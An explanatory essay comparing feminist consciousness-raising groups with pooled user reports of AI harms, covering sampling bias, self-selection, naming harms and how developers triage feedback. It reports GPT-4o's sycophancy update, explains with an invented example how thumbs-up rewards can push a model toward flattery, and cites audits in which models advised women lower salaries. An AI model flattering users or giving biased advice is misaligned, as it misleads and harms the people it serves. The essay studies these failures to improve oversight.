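# Consciousness-raising groups and the pooling of user reports about AI harms

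## What is being compared, and the terms needed

A person who gets a harmful answer from an AI system usually cannot tell why from one conversation. They may have worded the question badly, they may by chance have received an answer that hardly anyone else would get, or the system may be doing the same thing to thousands of other people who don't know about one another.

One proposed remedy is to pool what users report. A user report here means any message in which a person tells a developer, an authority or the public that an AI system harmed or failed someone. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) proposed standing mechanisms that would gather such reports about one system, combine them over time and lead to action when a pattern appears. Combining the reports, known as aggregation, is meant to turn them into evidence about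 the system as well as about each reporter. They reasoned that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, but many similar ones may. They drew on similar schemes in medicine and aviation, such as the US system for reporting harm after vaccination.

An older precedent comes from outside engineering and medicine. In the late 1960s, women in the United States began meeting in small groups to compare troubles that many of them had thought were private. They concluded that many of these troubles had a common cause outside the individual. Whether AI users' reports could reveal common causes in a similar way depends on what the women's groups did and on what a user of an AI system can see.

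### The women's groups

In a consciousness-raising group, a small number of people answered the same question from their own lives, then looked for what their answers had in common. The practice developed in New York Radical Women, which Robin Morgan, Carol Hanisch, Shulamith Firestone and Pam Allen founded in New York City in late 1967. The members were mostly in their twenties and came out of the civil rights and anti-war movements, where they had grown tired of men running everything. They met weekly in the New York office of the Southern Conference Educational Fund, an anti-segregation organisation where Hanisch was office manager.

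Hanisch, in *Women's Liberation Consciousness-Raising*, traces the name to a meeting early in 1968. Anne Forer, a member, said that she had only begun to think of women as an oppressed group, and that they needed to "raise our consciousness". She then listed things women did to make themselves attractive to men, such as playing dumb, dieting and going without their glasses. That autumn another member, Kathie Sarachild, wrote a programme for the practice and handed it out at a national conference near Chicago. It had a mixed reception at first, but Hanisch says there were soon groups in every major American city.

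New York was not the first place where women organised in this way. The historian Sara Evans (2015) mentions an earlier radical Black feminist group in New Rochelle and Mount Vernon, just outside New York, and others that appeared, apparently spontaneously, in places such as Seattle, New Orleans and Gainesville, Florida. Giardina (2019), a member of the Gainesville group, recounts its history in *Gainesville, Florida*. Two local women, Beverly Jones and Judith Brown, had written a paper calling for an independent, all-female movement. The Gainesville women met Hanisch and Sarachild at a conference in August 1968 and formed Gainesville Women's Liberation two weeks later. Hanisch moved to the town early in 1969 and wrote a memo there defending consciousness-raising, which other activists published as "The Personal Is Political". New York Radical Women broke up the same year, when its radical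 and socialist wings parted.

### Deployed AI models

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. The developer serves the same model to very many people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default behaviour could not capture every user's preferences. A flaw in a widely used model can therefore reach many people at once, even if it shows only in some of their conversations.

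Those people do not all get the same answer to the same question, partly because of chance. The model works out a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then makes a weighted random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that when a setting called temperature is zero, the software should always take the likeliest token, and that above zero the draw is random. In practice, some variation remains even at zero. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers repeatedly sent identical prompts to two small models. At temperature zero, one model gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and the other in about 9%. At 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. These figures do not show how often the substance of an answer changes, because they measure wording, and at zero the differing texts still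 shared most of their words. They do show why a user who gets a strange reply may be unable to reproduce it.

The answer can also depend on who is asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes ChatGPT's memory, which stores details about a user and feeds them into later conversations. Users ask the system to remember some of these details, and it selects others as potentially relevant. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore give the model different information.

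The model itself also changes, often without users knowing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates in about a year to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. One update, in late April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle, and it began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memory made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small number of users before launch, so two people who open the same product on the same day may be talking to different models.

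A ChatGPT user sees only their own conversations unless other people choose to make theirs public, whereas a member of New York Radical Women heard everyone's answers at a meeting.

### Why one user cannot tell a fault from chance

Suppose a tax chatbot gets the filing deadline wrong in 2% of its answers, and a fault raises that to 8%. Someone asks it about deadlines ten times, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance of exactly one wrong answer is about 17% without the fault and about 38% with it. Because that result is only a little more than twice as likely with the fault, it is weak evidence of one, and if such faults are rare, the chatbot is probably still working normally. About 43% of people who asked the faulty chatbot ten questions would see no wrong answers and would truthfully report that it works. Over 10,000 questions, though, the chatbot would make about 200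 mistakes without the fault and about 800 with it, a difference too large to be chance.

Something similar happened to users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a different purpose, which made the answers worse. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more faults with different symptoms had arisen by then. Some users complained while others saw nothing wrong, and Anthropic wrote that the early complaints were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback".

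An individual user would have learned little by asking again. One of the three faults could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, so a good second answer did not show that the system was working properly. When a request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users would have seen one poor answer after another. They had some reason to suspect their own prompts, since other people were getting good results from what was supposed to be the same model.

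The company could see far more than any user, but it had difficulty as well. Its tests did not capture the decline that people were describing, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three separate changes, each of which affected different users at different times. One change contained a bug that made the tool lose track of its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. At first, neither the company's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) commented that the many complaints had turned out to be based on real problems. Few users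 could have worked out the causes from their own sessions.

### Systematic failures and structural problems

Anthropic's misdirected requests were a systematic failure, meaning one that recurs because of how a system is built, trained or run, not because of one user's circumstances. Whether a user got a worse answer depended on the path the request took through the company's machines. No group of people stood to gain from the error, and the engineers had every reason to fix it once they understood it.

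A structural problem comes from the way power and resources are divided among groups of people, and it can exist without any malfunction. Housework was one of the women's examples. Hanisch (2006), in *The Personal Is Political*, recalls that when women in the movement demanded that men share the housework and childcare, critics on the left called this a personal problem between a woman and her man. The women in her wing of the movement answered that men benefited from the arrangement and that no woman could be expected to end it alone. The essay's title uses "political" in this sense, which Hanisch says refers to relationships of power and not to elections.

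Some cases are both. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports two large audits in which researchers asked four leading models for advice on negotiating a job offer for otherwise equivalent men and women. The models recommended higher salaries for the men. They also prioritised flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and pay, career advancement and mobility for men. The pattern closely matched a separate measure of how strongly people associate men with breadwinning and women with care. An earlier comparison of models, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), had also found that models advised substantially lower salaries for women, lower ones for people of colour and mostly lower ones for refugees. In another of its experiments, the bias favoured women, as models marked answers correct more often when they were attributed to a woman.

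The salary advice is a systematic failure, because it recurs across users and comes from what the models learned. It is also structural, because what they learned reflects the division of paid work and care between men and women. A woman who asks for advice sees one plausible figure and can't tell from her conversation that a man with the same record would have got a higher one.

This distinction determines how far the comparison with consciousness-raising extends. The women's groups compared their experiences and noticed that they matched, then asked who benefited from what they had found. For a purely technical fault, only the first step has an obvious counterpart. Asking who benefits helps little in understanding a misdirected request, but it helps a good deal with salary advice. A developer could correct the model so that it recommended the same pay to everyone, but the division of labour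 from which the model learned its advice would remain.

### Signal, denominator and self-selection

Whichever kind of problem lies behind them, reports need careful interpretation. Suppose that in February people ask the invented tax chatbot 10,000 questions about deadlines. It gets 200 of them wrong, and ten users report a mistake. In March, forty users do. Safety investigators call this jump a signal, a pattern in reports strong enough to justify investigation but not yet proof of a cause. The American vaccine scheme works the same way. As Dai and colleagues describe it, officials look for an adverse event that appears in reports more often than its baseline frequency, then study that vaccine and side effect more closely.

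The forty reports could have come about in at least three ways:

| | Questions asked | Wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that users report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| March, if the chatbot has developed a fault | 10,000 | 800 (8%) | 1 in 20 | 40 |
| March, if more people are using it | 40,000 | 800 (2%) | 1 in 20 | 40 |
| March, if a newspaper has told readers how to complain | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 1 in 5 | 40 |

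The denominator is the number of people or conversations that could have produced a report, whether or not they did. Without it, readers can't tell whether a chatbot drew more reports because it does more harm or because more people use it. Dai and colleagues encountered this limit when studying Reddit, a discussion site. After OpenAI released GPT‑4o in May 2024, posts in a ChatGPT forum about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially. The posts were a useful sign of change, but they could not show how common such use was among all ChatGPT users, because the researchers had no usage data to compare them with.

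The newspaper's effect in the last row is an example of self-selection, the distortion that arises when the people who report differ from those who do not. The chatbot in that row is as reliable as it was in February, and only the readiness to complain has changed. Self-selection also affects which mistakes come to light. A user who paid a fine because of a wrong deadline is more likely to write in than one who caught the error in time, and a user who has not yet discovered the mistake cannot write in. Self-selection is stronger on social media. Dai and colleagues point out that the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o was easy to expose there because it seemed to affect everybody and made for funny or alarming posts, whereas an undramatic failure that affects a small group of users may never spread. Statistical tests can help distinguish the table's rows, but they need figures for the middle columns,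 which the reports alone do not supply.

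## How a consciousness-raising group reached its conclusions

Members of a consciousness-raising group knew how many people they had asked, unlike someone reading a collection of complaints. If eight women each answered the same question, those with nothing to complain about answered too, so the group could draw conclusions that complaints alone can't support. But the eight women weren't necessarily typical, and members sometimes reasoned as if they were.

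### The procedure

Two members of New York Radical Women left detailed accounts. Hanisch described the practice in her February 1969 memo. Sarachild explained the thinking behind it in a 1973 talk to a conference of flight attendants, and later expanded the talk for print.

Hanisch wrote that members of a small group could take turns bringing a question. One of her examples was whether a woman would prefer a baby girl, a baby boy or no children, and why. Another was what happened to a relationship if the man earned more or less than the woman. The members went round the room, each answering from her own life, and at the end of the meeting they tried to sum up, generalise and make connections. Members did not need a grievance to answer either question. A woman whose pay had never caused trouble at home could tell the others that.

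The group had argued about whether to work like this. In *Consciousness-Raising*, Sarachild recalls that one member, Peggy Dobbins, wanted to study intensively the literature on biological differences between men and women. Sarachild thought this would be a waste of time because each side could quote its own studies, and nobody could measure such differences while men and women lived under such unequal conditions. The group decided to study women's lives by topic, such as childhood, jobs and motherhood. Members could read whatever they liked, but they would start from their own experience and test the books against it. At Anne Forer's suggestion, they would also ask each time who or what had an interest in keeping things as they were.

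Sarachild gave an example of what experience could establish. She had played dumb in front of men because men disliked clever women, and she said everyone in the group had done the same. It followed that women were more intelligent than men and researchers realised. Only the women could supply the crucial fact that they were pretending, and an outside observer might well have taken the pretence for lack of ability. The inference is a good one, but a roomful of women could not establish how many others pretended, or how often.

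Groups went round the room to pool as many people's experiences as possible. Sarachild insisted that the aim was "to produce truer" generalisations, never to do away with them. In the outline she handed out in 1968, *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising*, she lists cross-examination among the methods and asks members to look for a common root when women report opposite feelings and experiences. In an invented example, one woman gave up her job when she married and misses it, while another kept hers and is exhausted. The claim that couples assume the wife will run the household fits both women, whereas the claim that marriage makes women give up their jobs fits only the first. A third member can then say whether the broader claim fits her.

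Members did not have to act on what they said, which Sarachild thought would make their answers more honest. Women who feared having to act, especially alone, would keep quiet about anything they weren't ready to act on. The 1968 outline lists other reasons for holding back, such as fear of looking stupid or of losing a husband or a job if word got out, and tells organisers to make the group relatively safe.

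Not every group worked this way. A set of guidelines also headed *Consciousness-Raising*, from a collection of the National Organization for Women's branch in Jacksonville, Florida, describes groups of about six to ten. Each woman testified on the chosen topic, and the others could ask her to clarify but could not criticise or challenge her. Sarachild disliked such fixed rules and wrote that results were what counted. Hanisch recalled much later that some groups went further and tried to stop members drawing any conclusions from the testimony. A group like that would have gathered experiences without finding out what they had in common.

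### What Hanisch wrote

Hanisch's memo became famous under a title she didn't give it. She wrote it for the women's caucus of the Southern Conference Educational Fund, in reply to a colleague, Dottie Zellner. Zellner had argued that consciousness-raising was just therapy and had questioned whether the new movement was really political. Hanisch called her reply "Some Thoughts in Response to Dottie's Thoughts on a Women's Liberation Movement". As far as she knows, Shulamith Firestone and Anne Koedt chose "The Personal Is Political" when they printed it in a 1970 anthology. The phrase doesn't appear in the text. Library of America points out that the closest she came was "personal problems are political problems".

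Hanisch presented this as one of the first things women discovered in the groups, but she did not set out the steps that led them to it. She was defending the meetings against criticism, and she wrote mostly about what they had done for the people in them. The meetings had given her a political understanding that four years of reading and activism had not. She concluded that there were "no personal solutions at this time", only collective ones. She added that she would rather not have discussed her own problems, because the movement expected its women to be strong and have none.

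One result she reported was that members were beginning to stop blaming themselves, which she summarized as "Women are messed over, not messed up." Another was a theory that the New York group took "some ten months" to put into words. The theory, which its supporters called the pro-woman line, held that the bad things people said about women were myths, or described tactics that women used to get by, or were really good qualities that men ought to share. In this view, a woman who giggled and acted dumb was doing what it took to get or keep a job or a man. The theory thus explained such behavior by women's circumstances rather than their characters.

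Hanisch wrote that if the group had followed majority opinion when it started, its members would have been out demonstrating against marriage, having babies, housewives and women who wore make-up. She came to think it was a mistake to treat women's private choices as the problem. Some of that thinking still appeared in September 1968, when the group protested at the Miss America beauty pageant and a few demonstrators carried signs attacking the contestants. Hanisch thought the signs made enemies of women who suffered under the same beauty standards as everyone else.

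She later judged that the members had agreed early on that something was wrong but were mistaken about what it was. If they had voted after the first few meetings, they would have recorded that mistake as their finding. She didn't regard the theory as finished either. In her 2006 introduction, she withdrew the essay's claim that being at home was no worse for a woman than being in "the rat race of the job world", because she had come to agree with the suffragist Susan B. Anthony that a woman needs a purse of her own.

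### The argument people draw from the essay

Readers usually take from Hanisch's essay the argument that a private trouble stops looking private once enough people turn out to have it. She did not spell this argument out, but its steps are roughly as follows.

1. A woman does nearly all the housework in her home, although she and her husband both have jobs. The explanation may be personal: she has unusually high standards, say, or she married an unusually lazy man. Or it may be shared: couples in general live under an arrangement that leaves housework to the wife.
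2. Her own case fits both explanations equally well, and thinking harder about it will not tell her which is right.
3. The explanations disagree about other women. If the cause is personal, most women with different temperaments and different husbands should not have the trouble. If the cause is shared, most of them should.
4. She asks a number of women who differ from her in these ways, and most of them have it.
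5. The personal explanation is now less likely than it was, and the shared one more likely.

This conclusion is weaker than Hanisch's because it doesn't identify the common cause of the women's troubles. Some members of New York Radical Women argued from the beginning that women were brainwashed and complicit in their own oppression. Others in the wider debate said that women behaved as society had taught them to. Both explanations also propose a common cause, so six women out of seven saying "me too" supports them as much as it supports the pro-woman line.

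Hanisch also replied to the theory about teaching, writing that everyone can think of things they were taught to do and then rejected once the forces that kept them doing so had gone. Such cases are evidence of what happens when circumstances change, which can help distinguish one shared cause from another. An engineer uses the same kind of evidence when she withdraws an update to see whether the complaints stop. Forer's question about who benefits is also useful, but the women sometimes made too much of it. Men gained from unpaid housework and so had a reason to keep the arrangement, but people can benefit from an arrangement they did nothing to create.

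### A test with invented numbers

Eight married women with jobs meet to talk about housework. The first says she does nearly all of it in her home, and six of the other seven say the same. We assume that if her problem is personal, 20% of other such women have it too, each for her own reasons, and that if it is shared, 80% do.

If the cause is shared, the chance that exactly six of the seven say yes is 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2, or about 37%. If it is personal, the chance is 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8, or about 0.04%, so the answers are about 1,000 times as likely on the shared explanation. A woman who first thought the personal explanation ten times as likely as the shared one now has reason to think the shared one about a hundred times as likely. Six yeses are such strong evidence only because the group could have got a different result, such as two yeses, which would have favoured the personal explanation by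 64 to 1.

The calculation assumes that the seven women differ in every personal respect that might matter. If they are old friends who all married men from the same circle, six yes answers may only mean that those men are lazy. The members of New York Radical Women were much alike in age and political background. Sarachild acknowledged that the practice assumed most women were like the members. A group of similar people can't test that assumption, and differences of race and class among women gave reason to doubt it.

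The calculation also treats the answers as independent. In a real group, the women spoke in turn and heard one another, so the sixth speaker may have found it awkward to say that her husband did the cooking. Asking everyone to write down an answer before anyone spoke would have helped.

How the women came to attend the group matters more than either of these points. In the table, the two explanations stay the same and only the attendees change.

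| Who comes to the meeting | Chance that another woman says yes, if the cause is personal | Chance that she says yes, if the cause is shared | What six yeses out of seven show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with and without the trouble are equally likely to come | 20% | 80% | About 1,000 to 1 for a shared cause |
| Women with the trouble are four times as likely to come | 50% | 94% | About 5 to 1 for a shared cause |
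| Only women with the trouble come | 100% | 100% | Cannot happen: all seven say yes, which favours neither explanation |

A fairly mild bias in who attends removes nearly all of the evidence. In the last row there is none, and a bigger meeting would not provide any. In a town with 10,000 working wives, about 2,000 would have the trouble if its causes were personal and about 8,000 if the cause were shared. Either number would be enough to fill the largest hall in town with women who all said the same thing.

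The original groups probably belonged around the middle row. Women who went to women's liberation meetings were presumably more dissatisfied than women who stayed at home, but they had not come because of their answer to that evening's question, and the questions kept changing. A complaint channel belongs in the bottom row, because nobody asks users at large a question and the only people who write in already have something to report. A developer who knows how many users there are can still learn something from how many complain, but the complainers' agreement with one another is no evidence of whether the problem is widespread.

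Hanisch wrote that when women outside the movement disagreed with its members, the members attributed this to those women being "apolitical" and did not consider that their own thinking might be wrong. She wanted the movement to find out why such women stayed away. Her reasons were political, but a statistician would also advise asking the people who did not come.

### Carmita Wood and the naming of sexual harassment

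Everyone in the housework example knows what to ask about, but some troubles were hard to ask anyone about because they had no name. The best-known case is Carmita Wood's, which Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, pieces together from earlier histories.

Wood, a Black single mother of two, started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to work as an administrative assistant there, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He would deliberately brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and make suggestive movements with a hand in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She asked for a transfer, did not get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit,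 an official asked why she had left, and all she could say was that her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor rejected her claim and then her appeal.

In 1975 Wood took her story to Lin Farley, a former colleague, and Farley's consciousness-raising group. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a speak-out, a public meeting at which women would testify, and needed a name for the behaviour when they advertised the meeting. Somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

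Farley's own account is slightly different. She told the radio programme On the Media that she was teaching a course at Cornell on women and work, and held a consciousness-raising session in which the students talked about their jobs. Every one of them had quit or lost a job after rejecting sexual advances from a boss or manager. Farley left the class convinced that this behaviour needed a name. She tried out ideas with colleagues and other women, and settled on "sexual harassment of women at work" as the closest she could get. Women had talked about such behaviour before, she said, but without a name "we didn't know we were all talking about the same thing". The two accounts disagree about who found the phrase and what prompted the search for it, but in both, the women compared experiences before they found the name.

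It was striking that all of Farley's students had a story of harassment, because they had not signed up to talk about it. They had signed up for a course on women and work, though that may have attracted people with bad experiences of work. The subject of the speak-out, held in Ithaca, New York, on 4 May 1975, was announced in advance, so the testimony there could show what harassment was like but not how common it was. Karen Sauvigné, one of the activists, recalled asking all the women they knew and finding that "pretty much everyone" had a story of harassment. Her recollection appears in the notes to a documentary history, *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*.

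Naming sexual harassment made it possible to survey women who had never been to a meeting. The Working Women's Institute produced a preliminary survey in autumn 1975, and the magazine *Redbook* printed a questionnaire in January 1976. *Redbook* readers chose whether to respond, so that questionnaire had the same weakness as the table's middle row. The US Merit Systems Protection Board later surveyed federal workers, starting from a workforce rather than from people who had already come forward. Wood had been unable to give sexual harassment as her reason for leaving her job, but by 1979 a Wisconsin statute recognised it as a good reason when someone claimed unemployment benefit.

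### A missing concept or a missing hearing

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood the central example of what she calls hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. A person suffers it when she cannot make sense of an important social experience or explain it to others, in significant part because people have kept a group she belongs to from participating properly in shaping shared ideas. That exclusion distinguishes injustice from bad luck. A patient with a disease that no doctor has yet identified also lacks the words for it, but possibly nobody has wronged her. In Wood's case, Fricker argued, women had had little say in law, politics and the other places where people decide what counts as a reason for leaving a job.

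Fricker also discusses Wendy Sanford, who became depressed after her son was born in the 1960s. Sanford and her husband both blamed her for it. In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) recounts how a friend persuaded Sanford to come to a consciousness-raising session, where she learned that postpartum depression was a medical condition and not a personal failing. The session changed how Sanford understood her life. Unlike the session Wood attended, it did so by passing on a concept that other feminists already had.

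Several philosophers think Fricker's account understates how much people like Wood already understood. Clanchy notes that critics have asked why Wood would have taken her trouble to a feminist consciousness-raising group in particular if she could make no sense of it. Few dispute that she failed to explain it to the official. Rebecca Mason's *Two Kinds of Unknowing* argues that marginalised groups can be silenced in the dominant conversation while understanding and expressing their own experiences perfectly well. Medina's *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013) similarly objects to attributing a gap to a whole society, since a person may easily tell her friends what she cannot say to an official. The injustice may also lie in how listeners behave. Dotson's *A Cautionary Tale* develops the idea of contributory injustice, in which people in dominant positions keep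 using prejudiced concepts although marginalised groups have already worked out better ones.

Fricker has replied that her account already allowed for this. Goetze reports that Fricker uses "collective resources" to mean only the ideas that nearly anyone can use and expect nearly anyone else to understand. A group may have an excellent concept of its own and still suffer the injustice whenever its members have to deal with outsiders. Goetze agrees, and suggests that in every such case the person who had the experience or her listener cannot make sense of it at a crucial moment.

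That may settle the definition, but the two situations call for different remedies. If nobody has the concept, people need to meet and compare experiences until they find one. If they have it but officials won't listen, comparing more experiences will do little good, and the officials have to change.

Falbo (2022) adds a third possibility in *Hermeneutical Injustice*. Sometimes everyone has the right concept, but a wrong one keeps people from applying it. Her example is Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford University who sexually assaulted an unconscious woman. Everyone had the concept of a rapist, but the media usually portrayed rapists as strangers and monsters, and Turner fitted the picture of an all-American golden boy.

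All three situations can arise with a complaint form. Suppose a form asks users of a chatbot to choose between "inaccurate", "offensive", "unsafe" and "other". Thirty people have found that months of long conversations with the chatbot have drawn them away from their friends, and none of them has a word for this. Ten choose "inaccurate", because the chatbot was wrong about their friends, ten choose "unsafe" and ten choose "other". The developer's weekly totals rise slightly in three categories but don't show that thirty people have the same problem. A fixed list can count only the harms that somebody had already named when it was written. Wood's reasons were hidden in a similar way by the existing category "personal", which gave the department no cause to ask further.

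A comment box would keep more of the material, but somebody would still have to read the thirty comments together and notice what they shared. Falbo's point that a ready-made category that nearly fits can do more harm than none applies here too, because staff may think they understand a report once it is filed under "inaccurate". If Fricker's critics are right about many cases, some users will describe the trouble exactly and staff will still fail to take it up, a problem that new categories would not solve.

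Medina distinguishes between informants and inquirers. An informant passes on what she knows to somebody else, who decides what to ask and what the answers mean. An inquirer asks questions, proposes interpretations and judges them. Medina sees nothing wrong in treating people as informants, as long as they are also allowed to be more than that. The women in Hanisch's group were informants when they answered questions and inquirers when they chose the questions, summed up and argued about the cause. Even a well-designed form falls short of such a group because the user who fills it in is only an informant.

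Clanchy points to a different remedy, a generous basic income paid to everybody. Wood had to explain herself only because her income depended on an official accepting her reason for resigning. With a basic income, she would not have needed to make him understand. A software company can do something similar on a small scale by giving refunds without asking why. Users would not have to explain themselves, but the company would learn less about what went wrong.

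### Therapy, bias and feeling as evidence

Like Zellner, many on the left complained that consciousness-raising was therapy. Hanisch answered that therapy assumes somebody is sick and that the cure is personal, and she rejected both assumptions. She allowed that the meetings had therapeutic aspects, chiefly the end of self-blame, and was willing to call this "political therapy". Sarachild said that members listened to a woman's feelings to analyse the situation of women, not to analyse her. A woman who wanted to get something off her chest, she said, could talk to her friends. Sarachild also noticed that, although everybody agreed equal pay was a political issue, the same people called it therapy when women looked at housework, childcare and sex to work out why they weren't getting it.

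Members wanted different things from the groups. *Factors Influencing Women's Participation In Consciousness-Raising Groups* (1983) reports a nationwide survey in which the women's most important reason for joining was to examine women's roles and experiences. Housewives, women with children and women with more psychological symptoms gave more weight than others to getting psychological help. These results fit Sarachild's account of the purpose fairly well, but they also show that the critics had some basis for their view. Hanisch herself later complained of groups whose members only wanted support and never meant to analyse or do anything. By contrast, when one group heard that a member's boss would not pay what he owed her, they went straight to his restaurant and threatened to picket it, and he paid. Hanisch says that groups rarely took up one member's problem like this.

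The meetings' therapeutic value has little bearing on whether their conclusions were true. A woman who hears that her trouble is not her fault will probably feel better even if it is, so her relief should not be taken as evidence either way. The same applies to users who learn that a fault in the system, rather than their own clumsy prompts, may have spoiled their results.

A more serious charge is that the groups merely confirmed what their members already believed. The founders all considered themselves radicals before they began. Sarachild's 1968 outline starts from the premise that women have been oppressed since the beginning of human history, and lists ways in which women resist becoming conscious of it, including excusing the oppressor, thinking that one has power in the traditional role, and believing that one has found an adequate personal solution. Some women no doubt deceived themselves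 in these ways, but a member who said truthfully that she and her husband had sorted out the housework would have matched the list too. If a group counts her "no" as a hidden "yes", all seven women in the invented example say yes whatever the truth is, and the meeting ends up in the bottom row of the table even if nobody tampered with the invitations.

The groups did change their minds. The New York members gave up their original majority view, and Hanisch credits the members who argued against consciousness-raising with forcing her side to sharpen its theory. After meetings, her faction would argue about the evening's ideas at a nearby restaurant until two or three in the morning. Sarachild called her outline "just one hunch", and in it she told members to sort their valid fears from their invalid ones. But these revisions concerned how women were oppressed and what to do about it, not whether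 they were oppressed. Instructing members to find the common root of opposite experiences presupposed that there was one, so the procedure was better at improving an account of a shared cause than at discovering that there wasn't one.

In her outline, Sarachild wrote that feelings, such as a fear that something bad will happen, may carry information, and that members should examine a feeling before deciding whether to follow it or control it. Some critics objected that feelings are not evidence, but she didn't ask women to believe whatever they felt. Her approach seems right. If several secretaries dread being alone in a room with the same manager, their dread is a reason to find out what he does there, but it doesn't settle the question. Sarachild overreached when she claimed that women could get everything they had to know or prove "from the realities of our own lives", because a woman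 who knows that she plays dumb can't learn from her own life what proportion of women do.

Other women's testimony changed the journalist Susan Brownmiller's mind about rape. The Yale Review's *The Book That Changed How We Think About Rape* describes the Thursday-night sessions she attended in New York, sometimes with as many as fifty women. One evening a member threw down a newspaper and insisted that they discuss its front-page story, about a driver who had raped a woman hitch-hiking to her first women's liberation meeting. Brownmiller was sceptical. According to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Susan Brownmiller*, hearing other women talk about rape at a meeting in 1970 first convinced her that it was a political issue affecting all women and not just a crime that a smart woman could avoid. She went to more meetings and organised some herself, but came to think that meetings were not enough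 and that rape needed systematic study. In 1971 she began the research for *Against Our Will*, the first comprehensive history and analysis of sexual violence.

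## How AI developers collect and sort users' reports

When someone reports a problem with a chatbot to the company that runs it, the company's staff or software triage the report, which means they sort it by urgency and type and decide whether anyone will investigate it. In consciousness-raising groups, by contrast, the women who answered the questions also interpreted the answers.

Developers learn of problems through several routes, and much of the detail can be lost along the way. The table shows OpenAI's routes, which journalists and a former employee have described in some detail.

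| Route | What reaches OpenAI | Who deals with it, and what can follow | What easily gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one reply | Software adds up the verdicts, which can change how the next model answers | The reason, and anything that built up over many replies |
| In-app report | The disputed content and a category | Reviewers act on the content or close the report | Trouble that breaks no rule |
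| Support ticket | The user's own account, with any evidence | An automated screener replies, then support staff, who may pass it on | The seriousness of the case |
| Email to an executive | Whatever the writer wants to tell | The executive may order an inquiry | Everyone who doesn't think of writing |
| Social media | A story or screenshot that anyone can see | Public pressure can force a quick change | Dull or embarrassing failures |
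| Automated flag | A conversation that nobody need have reported | Reviewers dismiss it, ban the user or escalate | Whatever the software isn't looking for |
| Quality review | Ordinary chats without usernames | Contractors rate the replies to improve the model | What happened to the user afterwards |

### Thumbs and forms

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest report for a user to make and the hardest for a developer to interpret. A thumbs-down on an answer about tax could mean that the date was wrong, that the tone was rude or that the answer was correct but unwelcome. OpenAI can use the rating in training without knowing the reason for it. In a stage of training called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, software scores them, and the model changes so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct,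 safe and liked by users. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a user's click could alter the model without any employee looking at it.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can reply frankly or flatter her. The frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If thumbs make up a tenth of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.67 to 0.53. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.65 to 0.55. Although no user asked for flattery, the flattering reply scores higher whenever thumbs make up more than a third of the total.

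Users who report content in an app give a reason for the report. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on how they handle such reports, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the company's figures. The published table sorts reports by the violation users alleged, even though reviewers sometimes decide that the content broke a different rule and act on that one, or find no violation and close the report. A rise in one category therefore shows that users are alleging that violation more often, but not necessarily that it is happening more often.

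The waiting times can also mislead. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. Suppose reviewers handled 900 reports in one subcategory in an hour each, five in another in 30 hours each, and five in a third in 50 hours each. The category's median would be 30 hours, though nearly every report took one. If most reports were instead in the slowest subcategory, the same method could understate the typical wait.

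These reports concern content that breaks the law or OpenAI's terms. A user whose chatbot has been slightly too agreeable for a month may be unable to identify a single message that shows the problem.

Anthropic and Google collect user reports in much the same ways. Anthropic asks people to press thumbs-down when Claude answers badly, and gives programmers a command for reporting bugs in Claude Code. According to its help pages in 2025, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends the company the whole conversation, so staff can see what led up to the reply. This is useful because Anthropic's privacy rules otherwise limit what engineers can read, which slowed them down during the server faults of August 2025. Google's Gemini app also has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a separate form for legal complaints. In its 2025 privacy notice, Google warned users that human reviewers, some of them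 contractors, read a portion of chats, and that it could keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deleted them.

### The emails of March 2025

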